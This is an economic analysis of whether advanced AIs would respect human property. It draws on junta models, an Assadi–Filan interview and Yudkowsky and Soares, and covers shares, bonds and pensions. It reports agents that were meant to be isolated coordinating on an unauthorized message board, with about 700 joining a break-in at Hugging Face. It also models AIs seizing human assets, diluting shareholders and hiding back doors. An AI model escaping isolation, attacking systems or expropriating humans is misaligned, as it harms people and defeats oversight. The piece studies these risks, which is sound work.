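Economists have modeled the fear of being next among members of a junta. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that fairly large juntas can last if their members look far enough ahead, because a member who helps remove a colleague can't trust the others to stop there. Their related paper, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), gives a simple case in which three rulers of nearly equal power decide everything by majority vote. Any two could expel the third, but then the stronger of the two could expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to help expel the third, so all three stay.

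Fear would not protect a fourth ruler, because the other three could expel him and still be a stable group. When power is roughly equal, the only stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Fear therefore protects a member only if expelling him would make further expulsions likely.

By this logic, humans with no power would get no protection. If three AIs ruled together and stopped paying humans, there would still be three AIs, each as strong as before. In Grace's example, the winners become more vulnerable partly because their group shrinks from 100 to 60, but it would not shrink if the victims had no power to begin with. AIs would then have reason to worry only if taking human property changed what they expected of one another.

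### When today's useful AI becomes useless

Assadi thinks AIs would worry about being next because they will become obsolete too. He asked Filan to imagine three kinds of AI that divide the work, from A, the weakest, to C, the best. If AIs took everything from humans, the A AIs would notice that they were now the weakest group. Filan objected that AIs could draw the line between those who do useful work and those who don't. The A AIs do useful work, so the others would want to keep them.

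Assadi replied that better models will eventually replace the A AIs, leaving them with savings and nothing to sell, which is the position humans are already in. Under a rule that owners who stop producing lose their property, the A AIs would then lose theirs too. An AI that expects to be overtaken would therefore want a rule that protects owners who no longer produce, and attacking humans would undermine that rule.

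This version works most clearly if AI progress continues. Filan found that plausible, but thought progress might stop once AIs had made every improvement physics allows. Assadi answered that demand could still shift. Children's bracelets, for example, go in and out of fashion, and the AIs best at making one kind might be poor at making the next. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but he didn't want to rest the argument on that. Filan pointed out that a company building an AI to work would prefer one with no wish to retire.

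Upgrades could also remove AIs' fear of becoming obsolete. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves indefinitely too, if AIs could. Filan thought AIs would find it much easier. Developers can log how they trained an AI, inspect every artificial neuron and design the AI for later changes, while human brains did not evolve to be updated. Assadi suggested that a digital copy of a human brain would share some of these advantages, but Filan replied that nobody would have designed it from scratch. If Filan is right, an AI would need secure property mainly while it was saving for its next upgrade.

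Some AIs could also protect themselves by spending early. Assadi's essay describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and works and invests to buy more of them. If it expected to lose its savings once it became obsolete, it could spend everything on paperclips before then. It would give up some investment returns, but thieves would find little worth taking.

Humans who expect AIs to overtake them already face a similar choice about animals. Filan asked why, if the argument is right, people don't spare pigs to set a good example for AIs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about it, whereas AIs will always know that more AIs are coming. Filan responded that vegetarians are probably more common among people who work on AI risk than elsewhere, but still a minority.

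### Would weaker AIs demand more for their work?

The strongest AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they may still employ or trade with AIs that do. Filan proposed a case in which the best AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker ones make up 40 percent, and humans do no work. Assadi thought if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

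In the running example, human claims cost the strong AIs 50 a year. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 300 a year and, after a seizure of human property, expect to lose one-tenth of their pay in later seizures. They would need 333 to be as well off as before, so the strong AIs would save 50, pay 33 more in wages, and gain 17. If the weaker AIs expected to lose one-seventh, they would need 350, and the strong AIs would gain nothing. But the weaker AIs could demand a raise only if they had a better option than working for the old wage. They could also avoid much of the risk by spending their pay at once.

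Filan suggested that the strong AIs might take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves, whereas an army that conquered Alaska couldn't replace the Alaskans so easily. Assadi answered that large models would be wasteful for simple, repetitive jobs. If the best economy always needs small models, destroying the current ones achieves little, because somebody will have to build more. Filan agreed that small models would suit some jobs. But the replacements could be models that want neither wages nor property, and they would have no reason to strike when someone robbed humans.

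### How much fear would be enough?

Suppose an AI owns assets worth 100 and would gain 5 by joining a seizure of human property, but joining would make others more likely to take everything it owns later. If that loss would come in about 14 years, then at 5 percent interest it is equivalent to losing 50 today. Each percentage point of added risk therefore costs the AI 0.5, so it will refrain only if joining raises its risk by at least 10 percentage points.

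If AIs divide the seized property in proportion to what each already owns, the gain depends on how much humans have:

| Human share of all property | Gain to an AI that owns 100 | Added risk needed to deter it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 point |
| 4.8% | 5 | 10 points |
| 17% | 20 | 40 points |
| 33% | 50 | 100 points |

Alaska would be near the top of this table. Once humans own more than a third of everything, even knowing that it would later lose its own property would not deter the AI. If the later thieves also took what the AI had seized, the risk needed to deter it would be twice the human share, so no risk would be enough once humans owned more than half.

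The rise needed also depends on when the loss would come. If the AI expects to become obsolete in 5 years, a rise of about 6 points is enough to protect property worth 5 to it. If it expects to remain useful for 30 years, the rise has to be about 22 points. These figures assume that it spends its income. If it reinvested everything for 14 years, its 100 would grow to about 200, so it would have twice as much to lose and a rise of 5 points would be enough.

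Fear of being next gives an AI a reason to spare human property only if seizing it would raise the AI's own risk of seizure. An AI might think it has a 30 percent chance of losing everything to newer AIs whatever happens to humans. Sparing humans would then not protect it, however worried it was. There have already been many seizures of property in history, and one more might not change the AI's expectations much. The newer AIs might also decide based on what they stood to gain, without caring how earlier AIs had treated humans.

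The argument that AIs would spare human property for fear of being next is weakest while humans still own most things, as they do now. If AIs gained the power to take human property while humans still held 90 percent of everything, and they divided it in proportion to what each AI owned, an AI that joined in could gain nine times what it already had. The argument would become stronger if AIs gradually came to own most capital through ordinary business, but until then humans would need their own courts and armies to protect their property.

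## Could AIs take from humans and stop there?

AIs that valued secure property might still agree to enforce property rights only among themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Under such an agreement, an AI that saw humans robbed would have no reason to think its own property was less safe.

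### The hen's eggs and the city of mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could see taking human property the way people see a man taking eggs from his hen, which doesn't lead them to conclude that he will steal from them. Two AIs could agree on what belonged to each of them and promise not to take the other's things without a trade. They wouldn't need to agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight. People never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property of other cultures.

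Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the humans are supposed to obey. The humans would surely end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say when the arrangement would end or what would replace it. If AIs saw human ownership of the economy as equally absurd, they would expect it to end, and might see seizing human property as a long-overdue correction.

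Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows Katja Grace's example of ants, which could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. Humans already understand property and contracts. He compares humans to an ice cream seller on a beach, who lacks Amazon's software and legal expertise but doesn't have to worry that Amazon will take his cart.

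In their interview, Filan objected that many animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people don't grant them even that right. Assadi answered that animals don't respect that right themselves. Filan also expected AIs to develop forms of business that humans couldn't understand, just as ants can't understand a joint-stock company. Assadi thought humans could still keep the kinds of property they did understand, as the ice cream seller does without understanding Amazon's corporate structure.

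The ice cream seller is a weak example here because he and Amazon are subject to the same police and courts, and because he owns only a cart. Humans living off their investments would be more like an ice cream seller who owned most of Amazon and had no police or courts to turn to if its managers stopped paying him.

The comparison with mice is also imperfect because nobody in their city bought a house from a mouse. AIs that had bought land and shares from humans under human law would have their ownership recorded in the same registers as that of humans. They could cancel the human entries and keep the rest, but they would first have to agree on which entries to cancel.

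### Where would AIs draw the line?

An obvious line between AIs and humans would make it much easier for AIs to agree to take from humans and stop there. Grace sees two dangers in such a line. First, if everyone expects all AIs to side against all humans, an AI can join in without the risky recruiting that a plot normally needs. Second, if no other line were as obvious, the robbery would look like a special case, and AIs could reasonably expect the taking to stop with humans.

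She therefore hoped for a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, and thought separate laws for robots and humans would be terrible. Hanson wanted humans and robots to share the same law, and in *Chalmers Reply #2* he also recommended making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent. He later applied the idea to "ems", computer emulations of human brains, which he thought might hesitate to rob ordinary humans if the two groups shared legal and financial systems and many social ties. A critic quotes this passage in Econlib's *The Age of Em* (2016) and calls the argument much weaker than it looks. Unlike other AIs, emulated people would at least start with human friends and relatives.

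The American state laws that exclude AI from the definition of a person go against Grace's advice. They may help humans keep control for now, but they also write the division between humans and AIs into law.

To estimate how much blurring the line would help, suppose there are ten kinds of owner, from ordinary humans (kind 1) through people with brain implants and mixed firms to the most capable AIs (kind 10). Whenever one kind loses its property, there is some chance that the remaining owners rob the next. Also suppose that owners refuse to join the first robbery only if it raises their own risk of being robbed by at least 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example of an AI that owns 100 and would gain 5.

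| Chance that each robbery leads to the next | Risk to kind 2 | Risk to kind 5 | Risk to kind 10 | Kinds that refuse to join |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0 of 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% | 3 of 9 |
| 70% | 70% | 24% | 4% | 6 of 9 |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 39% | 9 of 9 |

If the other nine kinds are equally powerful, a majority refuses only when the chance is at least 63 percent. Blurring the line between humans and AIs would therefore protect humans only if there were also no clear line between weaker and stronger AIs. Otherwise, a few borderline kinds would refuse, but the strongest AIs would expect to be safe.

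David Friedman's theory of property helps explain why some boundaries are stable. Two people dividing a dollar could haggle forever, but an even split stands out. A person who insists on it is believable because, if she gave it up, she wouldn't know where the bargaining would end. A comment on *Property as Coordination Minimization* extends this to property in general, where a recognized set of owners saves everyone from endless negotiation over who gets what.

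Assadi relies on a similar idea. He thinks AIs would keep the existing system unless they would gain more than they lost by switching to another obvious arrangement, and "property for AIs only" is one such arrangement. Humans would lose their property under it, but AIs would still have to decide how to divide what they took. They might fight over it, although an obvious way to avoid that would be to divide it in proportion to what each already owned.

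Assadi also points out that most ways of dividing the world into groups, even natural ones, don't lead to war. He sees no reason why a conflict should put all AIs on one side and all humans on the other, unless people had denied AIs rights and given them a common grievance. He cites slave revolts that led to indiscriminate killing, such as the massacre of the French in Haiti in 1804. But AIs wouldn't need a grievance to agree to take property from people who couldn't defend it.

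Assadi thinks total expropriation has been rare even after conquest, and that it happened mostly where the two sides had no legal system in common. One of his examples seems to support the other side of the argument. Under Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi says this hurt the United States because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But the people who learned to fear for their property were other Native Americans, and white Americans don't seem to have concluded that their own farms were in danger.

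Filan had a different worry about the same case. Even if no AI found it worthwhile to rob humans, each might have a 0.5 percent chance of doing it anyway, and after the first robbery the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs acted independently, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one would rob humans. With 1,000 AIs, the chance would be over 99 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other to protect the system. They would do so only if they saw robbing humans as a threat to it.

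### Can AIs verify each other's promises?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could inspect one another's minds to check whether a partner planned to steal, so an AI may not have to infer a partner's intentions from its treatment of humans. If existing minds were too hard to read, two AIs might redesign themselves to be readable, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent them.

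Humans couldn't make the same deals, because they probably couldn't design a trustworthy joint AI or spot a design that would cheat them. So even if AIs had trouble trusting each other at first, they could solve the problem in a way that left humans out.

Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but he doubts that their coordination problems will disappear. In bargaining theory, even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, mainly because they can't convincingly reveal private information or can't commit to keeping the agreement.

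Suppose two AIs have taken human property worth 100 and must divide it, but fighting over it would destroy 10. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 54 from a fight (60 percent of 90), and no split of the 100 can give both that much. Each could try to prove its strength, but that might reveal weaknesses the other could exploit. Even if they agreed on a split, the stronger one might later try to take more.

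Inspection would help with both problems, but Assadi thinks AIs will find it difficult because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Exchanging copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a network behaves, wouldn't reveal their intentions. If they jointly built an enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, one party might hide a back door in it. Less sophisticated AIs might be unable to check for one, which would leave them in much the same position as humans.

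Assadi and Filan agreed that it would clearly be useful to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand situations to see whether they would cheat you. Assadi thought humans could take part in this too if they had digital copies of their brains. Filan thought it would be much cheaper with AIs. Assadi replied that the extra cost might be a reason not to employ humans, but not a reason to exclude them from a property system when so much capital was at stake.

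Filan also thought it would be a strange coincidence if the last big advances in coordination were language and trade, which humans already have. Assadi answered that AIs would then expect further advances that some of them might miss. Those AIs would fear exclusion just as the ones that expect to become obsolete do. The argument is weaker for AIs that have reached the last advance, since nobody could leave them behind.

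Bargaining failures between AIs are not enough to protect humans, because two AIs that distrust each other might fight over human property instead of leaving it alone. Distrust protects humans only if AIs judge one another by how they treat humans, or if a weaker AI needs humans as allies against a stronger one.

### When can a group remove a member safely?

Acemoglu and colleagues model the need for allies in their work on juntas, where nobody can make a binding promise. A group can remove everyone else if its members hold more than half of the total power, but it lasts only if no smaller group inside it could then do the same and last. The survivors divide everything in proportion to their power. If several groups could win and last, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares.

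Applying this rule to AIs and humans gives some odd results:

| Power of each AI | Power of humans | Who remains |
|---|---:|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | none | All three AIs |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.1 | The three AIs, without humans |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | Both AIs and humans |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2 | The AIs with 3 and 4, and humans |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 10 | The three AIs, without humans |

In the first case, as in the earlier example of three rulers, no AI will help remove another for fear of being next.

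Adding humans with a power of 0.1 does not change how safe the AIs are. The AIs hold 12 of the total power of 12.1, and after removing the humans they are back in the first case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to exclude humans in this way, and in this case the model supports their view.

In the third case, two AIs have power of 4 and 5, and humans have 2. The AIs could easily remove the humans, but the AI with 5 would then outvote the one with 4, so the weaker AI protects the humans to save itself. Humans would not join either AI against the other, because the AI they helped would remove them next, so all three stay. In this case, humans need a power of at least 1, the gap between the AIs. If the AIs had 4.9 and 5, humans with only 0.2 would be safe.

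In the fourth case, the two weaker AIs would rather partner with humans than with the strongest AI. The AI with a power of 3 would get a quarter of everything in a group with the other two AIs, but a third in a group with humans and the AI with a power of 4. If humans had a power of 10, however, they would be the strongest party, and the other members of any group they joined would have to fear them. The three AIs would have a combined power of 12, so they could remove the humans and remain stable.

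In this model, humans' safety depends on whether an AI needs them as allies, and having more power can make them less welcome in that role. Shares would count as power only if they gave humans control over something useful in a conflict, such as weapons or chip plants.

The model leaves out binding agreements, which Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could make. In the third case, the weaker AI gets 36 percent of everything if humans stay. If the two AIs removed the humans and the stronger one could bind itself not to attack afterwards, the weaker one would get 44 percent. Humans would therefore lose their protection in that case if AIs could reliably inspect each other's minds and so make such agreements binding. If Assadi is right that AIs will stay opaque to each other, the protection could last.

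It also leaves out production. Suppose the two AIs would together produce 900 a year after removing the humans, and the stronger would get 500 of that. If removing the weaker AI too would cut output below 500, the stronger would rather keep it. Knowing this, the weaker AI could safely help remove the humans, whose absence would not reduce output.

Changes in power could work in humans' favor. Suppose AIs with power 3, 4 and 5 had removed the humans, and the strongest then grew to 8. It could outvote the other two, whose combined power is 7. If those two had kept humans with a power of 2 as allies, their side would have 9 and could remove the strongest AI. AIs that expect a rival to grow stronger might therefore want to keep humans as allies, provided that humans still had enough power to change the outcome.

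### What if one AI, or a group acting as one, had all the power?

If a single AI were in control, no other agent could learn from how it treated humans, and it would need no allies. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any number of copies as one AI if they don't seriously compete. A single AI in this sense could emerge if one developer's AI made a breakthrough and used its head start to dominate the rest. Rival AIs might also build a joint successor, or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares say whether any of this would happen is "a hard call", but they think a safety plan should not depend on AIs remaining divided.

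Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10 percent. In such an explosion, AIs improve their own software so fast that one AI could get far ahead of everyone else. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and they take 12 months to double the total research effort so far. If r is 2, the software becomes four times as efficient, so the AIs work four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 6 months. The one after that takes 3, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit within two years. If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24, so progress slows down.

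Assadi cites estimates of r between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors and under 1 for soybean yields. He thinks r for recent AI is about equally likely to be above or below 1, but adds that recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data. In a software explosion, AIs would have to use the chips they already had and produce their own data, which is possible for chess but not for learning new facts about geography. He therefore considers an explosion unlikely.

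He also expects a long period of cooperation, because AIs' skills are uneven. At the start of 2026, they could beat most professional programmers in contests but struggled to book flights. If AIs become useful at different jobs at different times, many kinds could acquire property before any one kind could do without the others.

The evidence from 2026 gives some support to both sides. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks AIs can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Epoch AI's index of general capability, however, rose steadily by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, which is rapid progress but doesn't look like an explosion.

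AIs have taken on more of the research. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, although it used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" the same month, but Help Net Security reported that humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. We can't tell from this whether r is above 1, because spending on chips was also rising quickly.

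No developer appears to have a decisive lead among released models. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 in early September, and a new Anthropic model reached 58 later that month. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for a model anyone can download. The gap may be larger than released models indicate, however. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was holding back a newer model over safety concerns.

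Whether a small lead matters depends on r. If capability doubles every four months, a developer three months ahead stays about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. In the example where r is 2, a rival three months behind would have completed only three doublings of research effort by the time the leader reached physical limits. So if an explosion is possible, close competition today is weak evidence against a single dominant AI.

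AIs could also act together without any one developer getting ahead of the others. In August, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents easily found a common project, but about 500 did not join it, so they were not yet a single agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

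If each developer's AIs learned to act together, the economy might contain millions of AIs but only a few independent powers. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a group of five powers of roughly equal strength would not be stable, because three of them could remove the other two, along with any humans too weak to change the outcome.

Assadi told Filan that he put the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the risk to the possibility of a single godlike AI, a problem he said property rights could not solve. A group of AIs that trusted each other completely would be as free to rob humans as a single AI, and it could form gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

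## Are shares, bonds and pensions equally safe?

Even a payer strong enough to ignore every human claim would gain more by refusing some than others. A bond promises fixed sums, so refusing to pay it saves only those sums. A share entitles its holder to part of whatever a company earns, so the gain from taking it grows with the economy.

Tomz and Wright (2008) similarly compare defaulting on a loan with taking over a foreign-owned business. A government that defaults keeps the interest and principal it still owes, while one that takes over a business gets the business's future income. They expect opportunistic governments to be most tempted to take businesses in booms, when payments to investors are highest. Desperate governments have a different motive, and which motive matters more depends on how much their leaders dislike risk. An AI-run economy might boom for decades, which would make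 shares a more tempting target than bonds.

Suppose bonds and shares each cost the payer 20 a year in an economy that produces 1,000, and that output then grows by 30 percent a year with stable prices. After 20 years, output is about 190,000:

| Claim | Yearly payment after 20 years | Percentage of output |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Fixed payment** | 20 | 0.01% |
| **Shares that keep pace with output** | 3,800 | 2% |
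| **Shares that lose 5% of their portion each year** | 1,360 | 0.7% |

If defaulting on either the bonds or the shares would cost the payer 0.1 percent of its output a year, the loss at the start, when output is 1,000, is only 1. That is less than the payer would save by defaulting on either. After 20 years the loss is 190, which is far more than the fixed bond payment but still less than the payment due on the shares. Growth therefore makes bonds safer, but only if the damage from a default grows with the economy.

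### Why managers pay shareholders at all

Managers could keep much of their company's cash by never declaring a dividend. DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, studied the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002. Together these companies held $160 billion in cash, or 6 percent of their assets. If they had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion, or 51 percent.

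In *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2000) tested two explanations for why insiders pay out so much money in dividends. One is that minority shareholders pressure them into it, in which case dividends should be higher where shareholders have stronger legal rights. The other is that insiders want a reputation for treating minority shareholders decently so they can sell more shares later, in which case dividends should be higher where those rights are weak and investors have little else to rely on. Data on 4,000 companies in 33 countries supported the first explanation.

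This is discouraging for shareholders who could no longer go to court. The reputation motive would not help them much either once AI-run companies stopped selling new shares to humans. But shareholders had some legal rights even in the countries that protected them least, so we can't infer from the data what companies would pay if shareholders had none.

*Outside Equity* (Myers, 2000) assumes that investors can enforce their rights to a company's assets but can't stop insiders from capturing its cash. Each period, the insiders pay a dividend just large enough to keep the investors in for one more period. In *A Lintner Model of Payout and Managerial Rents* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2010), shareholders' only power is to take over the company and throw out its managers. This is costly because shareholders have to organize and may lose the managers' expertise.

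Suppose a company without debt is worth 1,000 and earns 50 a year. If a takeover would leave shareholders with 80 percent of that value, managers must pay them 40 a year and can take the other 10 in high salaries, job security and perks. Shareholders accept the 40 because they would get no more from a takeover.

AI managers could be much harder to replace. If the company would be worth only 200 without them, they could keep their jobs by paying a dividend of 10, and spend the other 40 on computing power for themselves. They could make this cut in the dividend, from 40 to 10, without breaking any promise. If shareholders couldn't dismiss them at all, the managers could pay no dividend. As with the data center that creditors might seize, human owners would do best if rival AIs competed for the managers' jobs.

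### When the investor can't take the plant home

Companies that build mines and factories abroad have a similar problem, which the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain in 1971. Before a company invests, it can choose another country, so the host government offers attractive terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize the mine.

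Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain how the company's position gets worse. Local firms learn to do its job, and the government sees less benefit in keeping it, especially if the mine is unexpectedly profitable and the company sends large profits home. They also cite Chile's 1971 nationalization of its copper industry as evidence that allies matter. Kennecott, an American company that had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, an American company with no Chilean allies, got nothing.

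Manufacturers have often fared better. Their investments tend to be smaller and easier to move, and host countries have trouble copying their technology. Foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them and the government hoped for more technology.

Human investors in an AI-run economy would be more like the copper companies. They might have paid for the data centers and chip plants, but they couldn't take them away. The AIs would already know how to run these facilities, and the investors would have no new technology to offer.

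*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) examines why a host government wouldn't seize everything from a foreign company. In the paper's model, no court can stop the government from keeping a year's output, but if it does, the company never invests there again.

Suppose the company invests 100 each year in equipment that produces goods worth 160 and then wears out. The government can take the 160 once, or leave the company alone and receive a yearly payment. At 5 percent interest, the government prefers the payments if they are at least 7.6 a year, starting now. The company makes a profit of 60 before that payment, so it can keep up to about 52 a year.

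The company can do better still by paying the government nothing at first and promising more later. As the later payments come closer, the government has more to lose by seizing output, so the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore starts small and grows, while the company's expected returns fall. The obsolescing bargain can be part of a plan that both sides accept. But if the government is so impatient that investment cannot reach its most profitable level, the government eventually gets all the expected profit.

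In Thomas and Worrall's model, the government doesn't seize the company's investment because it can't run the project itself and needs the company's skills as well as its money. They note that if the government needed only money, it could save what it seized, as the defaulter does in Bulow and Rogoff's model. Human shareholders would have only money to offer, so the safety of their shares would depend on whether AIs still needed that money.

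Governments have left most foreign property alone. According to figures that Thomas and Worrall cite, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up 4.4 percent of the book value of all foreign-owned firms in those countries. Cole and English find in *Direct Investment* that investors are more likely to be safe when foreign investment is high, although a host country may still gain from taking their property in bad times.

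Punishing a seizure can also put the remaining property at risk. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the petrol distribution facilities of three oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the others. As Thomas and Worrall explain, it had nothing more to lose once the aid was gone. Human creditors could make the same mistake. If they threatened to stop all cooperation over any default, a payer that found it worthwhile to take human shares would have no reason to keep honoring bonds and pensions. A separate penalty for each kind of claim would give the payer a reason to keep paying the rest.

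### How shares lose value without a seizure

AI managers could also reduce the value of humans' shares without taking any of them, by selling new shares to AIs for less than they are worth. Suppose a company worth 1,000 has 100 shares and humans own 60 of them. If it sells 100 new shares to AIs for 10 each, humans own 30 percent of a company worth 2,000, so their shares are still worth 600. But if it sells the new shares for 1 each, the company is worth 1,100 and the human shares are worth only 330.

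Managers could get a similar result by selling the company's best data center, worth 500, to an AI-owned firm for 50. The company would lose 450, and its human shareholders would bear 270 of that. In either case, existing AI shareholders would lose money too, unless they could buy the cheap new shares or owned part of the firm that bought the data center.

Company law often restricts such deals. Existing shareholders may have the right to buy new shares first, vote on a large sale, or sue if the price is unfair. If humans could no longer enforce these rules, AI shareholders still might, so managers would have to find deals that hurt only the human shareholders.

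Human ownership could shrink in importance even if nobody cheated. When an economy changes rapidly, much of its growth comes from new kinds of business, and a fund that tracks today's large companies would miss the early part of that growth. Some new firms need so little money that they can fund their growth from their own profits and never sell shares to outsiders. Owners of existing capital don't know in advance how much it is worth to a new firm, so they can't charge the full amount. AIs could keep the difference and reinvest it, much as industrialists did when they overtook the landed aristocracy.

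Suppose existing owners lose 1 percent of their share of all capital to newcomers in each round of investment. After 100 rounds, they have about 37 percent of their original share left (0.99^100). If they lose 10 percent per round, they have about 35 percent left after ten rounds. Faster growth would probably shorten the rounds.

The calculation assumes that humans never regain any of this capital. They might, for example by buying shares in AI-founded companies. If humans regained 0.5 percent of AI-held capital in each round while losing 1 percent of their own, their share of total capital would settle at one-third. They could also become much richer while their share fell. If total capital grew by 30 percent per round and they lost 1 percent of their share, their wealth would still grow by nearly 29 percent.

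This kind of dilution threatens human influence more than living standards. It might even protect what humans still own, because AIs would have less to gain by taking it.

### Bonds that become cheap to honor

Bondholders would fall behind much faster. Suppose humans hold bonds worth 400 in an economy that produces 1,000 a year, and they reinvest all their interest at 3 percent. If the economy grows 30 percent a year, then after 20 years they have 722, while the economy produces about 190,000 a year. Relative to output, their bonds have fallen to about 1 percent of their starting value. A day and a half of the economy's output would repay the whole debt.

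Anyone who wanted to sell early would find this out sooner. If other investments returned 30 percent a year, a 20-year bond with a face value of 100 that paid 3 percent a year would sell for about 10. The issuer could then buy it back and owe nothing more, without breaking a promise. Holders of short-term bonds would lose much less, because they could soon lend again at a higher rate if anyone still wanted to borrow from them.

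These figures depend on stable prices. If total spending stayed the same while output grew by 30 percent a year, prices would fall by about 23 percent a year. The bonds would then grow relative to output and become more expensive to honor. But a payer that issued the money could create enough of it to keep prices from falling.

A government could also make prices rise. With interest at 3 percent and inflation at 8 percent, money left in bonds loses 38 percent of its purchasing power in ten years. Savers who expect this try to move their money elsewhere, so governments have sometimes stopped them by capping interest rates, requiring banks and pension funds to hold government bonds, and restricting transfers abroad. Economists call such policies financial repression.

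Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia studied how governments used these policies to reduce their debts after the Second World War. Between 1945 and 1980, interest rates in advanced economies were below inflation about half the time. In a sample of 12 countries, governments saved an average of about 1 to 5 percent of GDP a year in interest. In the running example, 5 percent would be 50 a year, as much as the payer would save by refusing all human claims.

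An AI payer could use the same methods, although rapid growth would give it little need to. It would have more reason to use them if growth were slow and the debt stayed large. Inflation would also hurt AIs that held money or ordinary bonds, but they could avoid most of the damage by using contracts priced in units of computing power. Humans would not have that protection if the payer let only AIs use such contracts.

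Bonds linked to a price index would protect humans from inflation if somebody measured prices honestly. Starting in 2007, Argentina's government understated inflation for years while part of its debt was linked to prices. Even an honest index would preserve only what the bonds could buy, and their value would still shrink as a share of growing output.

### Pensions when the payers never age

Pension plans in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, hold tens of trillions of dollars in shares, bonds and other assets. These funded pensions can't be much safer than the assets behind them. But a large pension fund can challenge a company's managers more cheaply than thousands of small shareholders can. In Lambrecht and Myers's model, the managers would then have to pay a higher dividend, provided the fund still took instructions from humans.

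Pay-as-you-go pensions, which current workers pay for, depend on a different incentive. Paul Samuelson described the basic arrangement in 1958, using a model in which people can't store goods for old age or make contracts with workers who aren't born yet. They can still retire if each generation supports the one before it and expects the next to do the same. If wages are constant and the number of workers grows by 2 percent a year, contributions earn a 2 percent return, even though nobody invests them.

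Each generation might prefer to pay nothing into a pension system and still collect a pension later. Thomas Cooley and Jorge Soares (1999) model a pension system that survives repeated majority votes because voters expect to lose their own pensions if they abolish it.

Suppose people work from 25 to 65, pay 10 a year into a pension system, and then receive 20 a year until they die at 85. There are equal numbers of people at every age, and interest is 5 percent. A 30-year-old would rather abolish the system, because the contributions she still has to make are worth 164 today and her pension is worth only 45. But everyone aged 49 or over gains by keeping it, since they have already made most of their contributions. They make up 60 percent of voters, so the system survives.

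An AI that didn't age would never reach the point where it gained from keeping the pension system. If it paid in 10 a year forever and never drew a pension, abolishing the system would be worth 200 to it. Contributions from human workers couldn't replace the AI's, because wages would be a tiny part of income. Human governments could tax AI-run firms instead, but only while they had the power to make those firms pay.

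Assadi relies on AIs expecting to become obsolete. That expectation might lead them to support pensions, as the expectation of growing old does for people. An AI that expected five more useful years might support a pension for obsolete AIs. If it paid 10 a year for those five years and then received 20 a year for the next 20, it would gain about 150 in present value.

A pension system in which each generation of AIs depended on later AIs for support would not need to include humans, because nobody would depend on them. AIs might include humans anyway if they wanted a simple rule that would be hard to narrow, such as a pension for everyone who had once worked. That rule would cover today's workers but not grandchildren who had never had a job.

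Pensions have one advantage over shares, which is that they eventually end, while heirs can keep shares forever. At 5 percent interest, paying pensions of 50 a year for 20 years has a present value of about 620, compared with 1,000 for paying 50 a year forever. A payer that closed the system to new members would know that its costs would end, and might find it easier to wait than to default.

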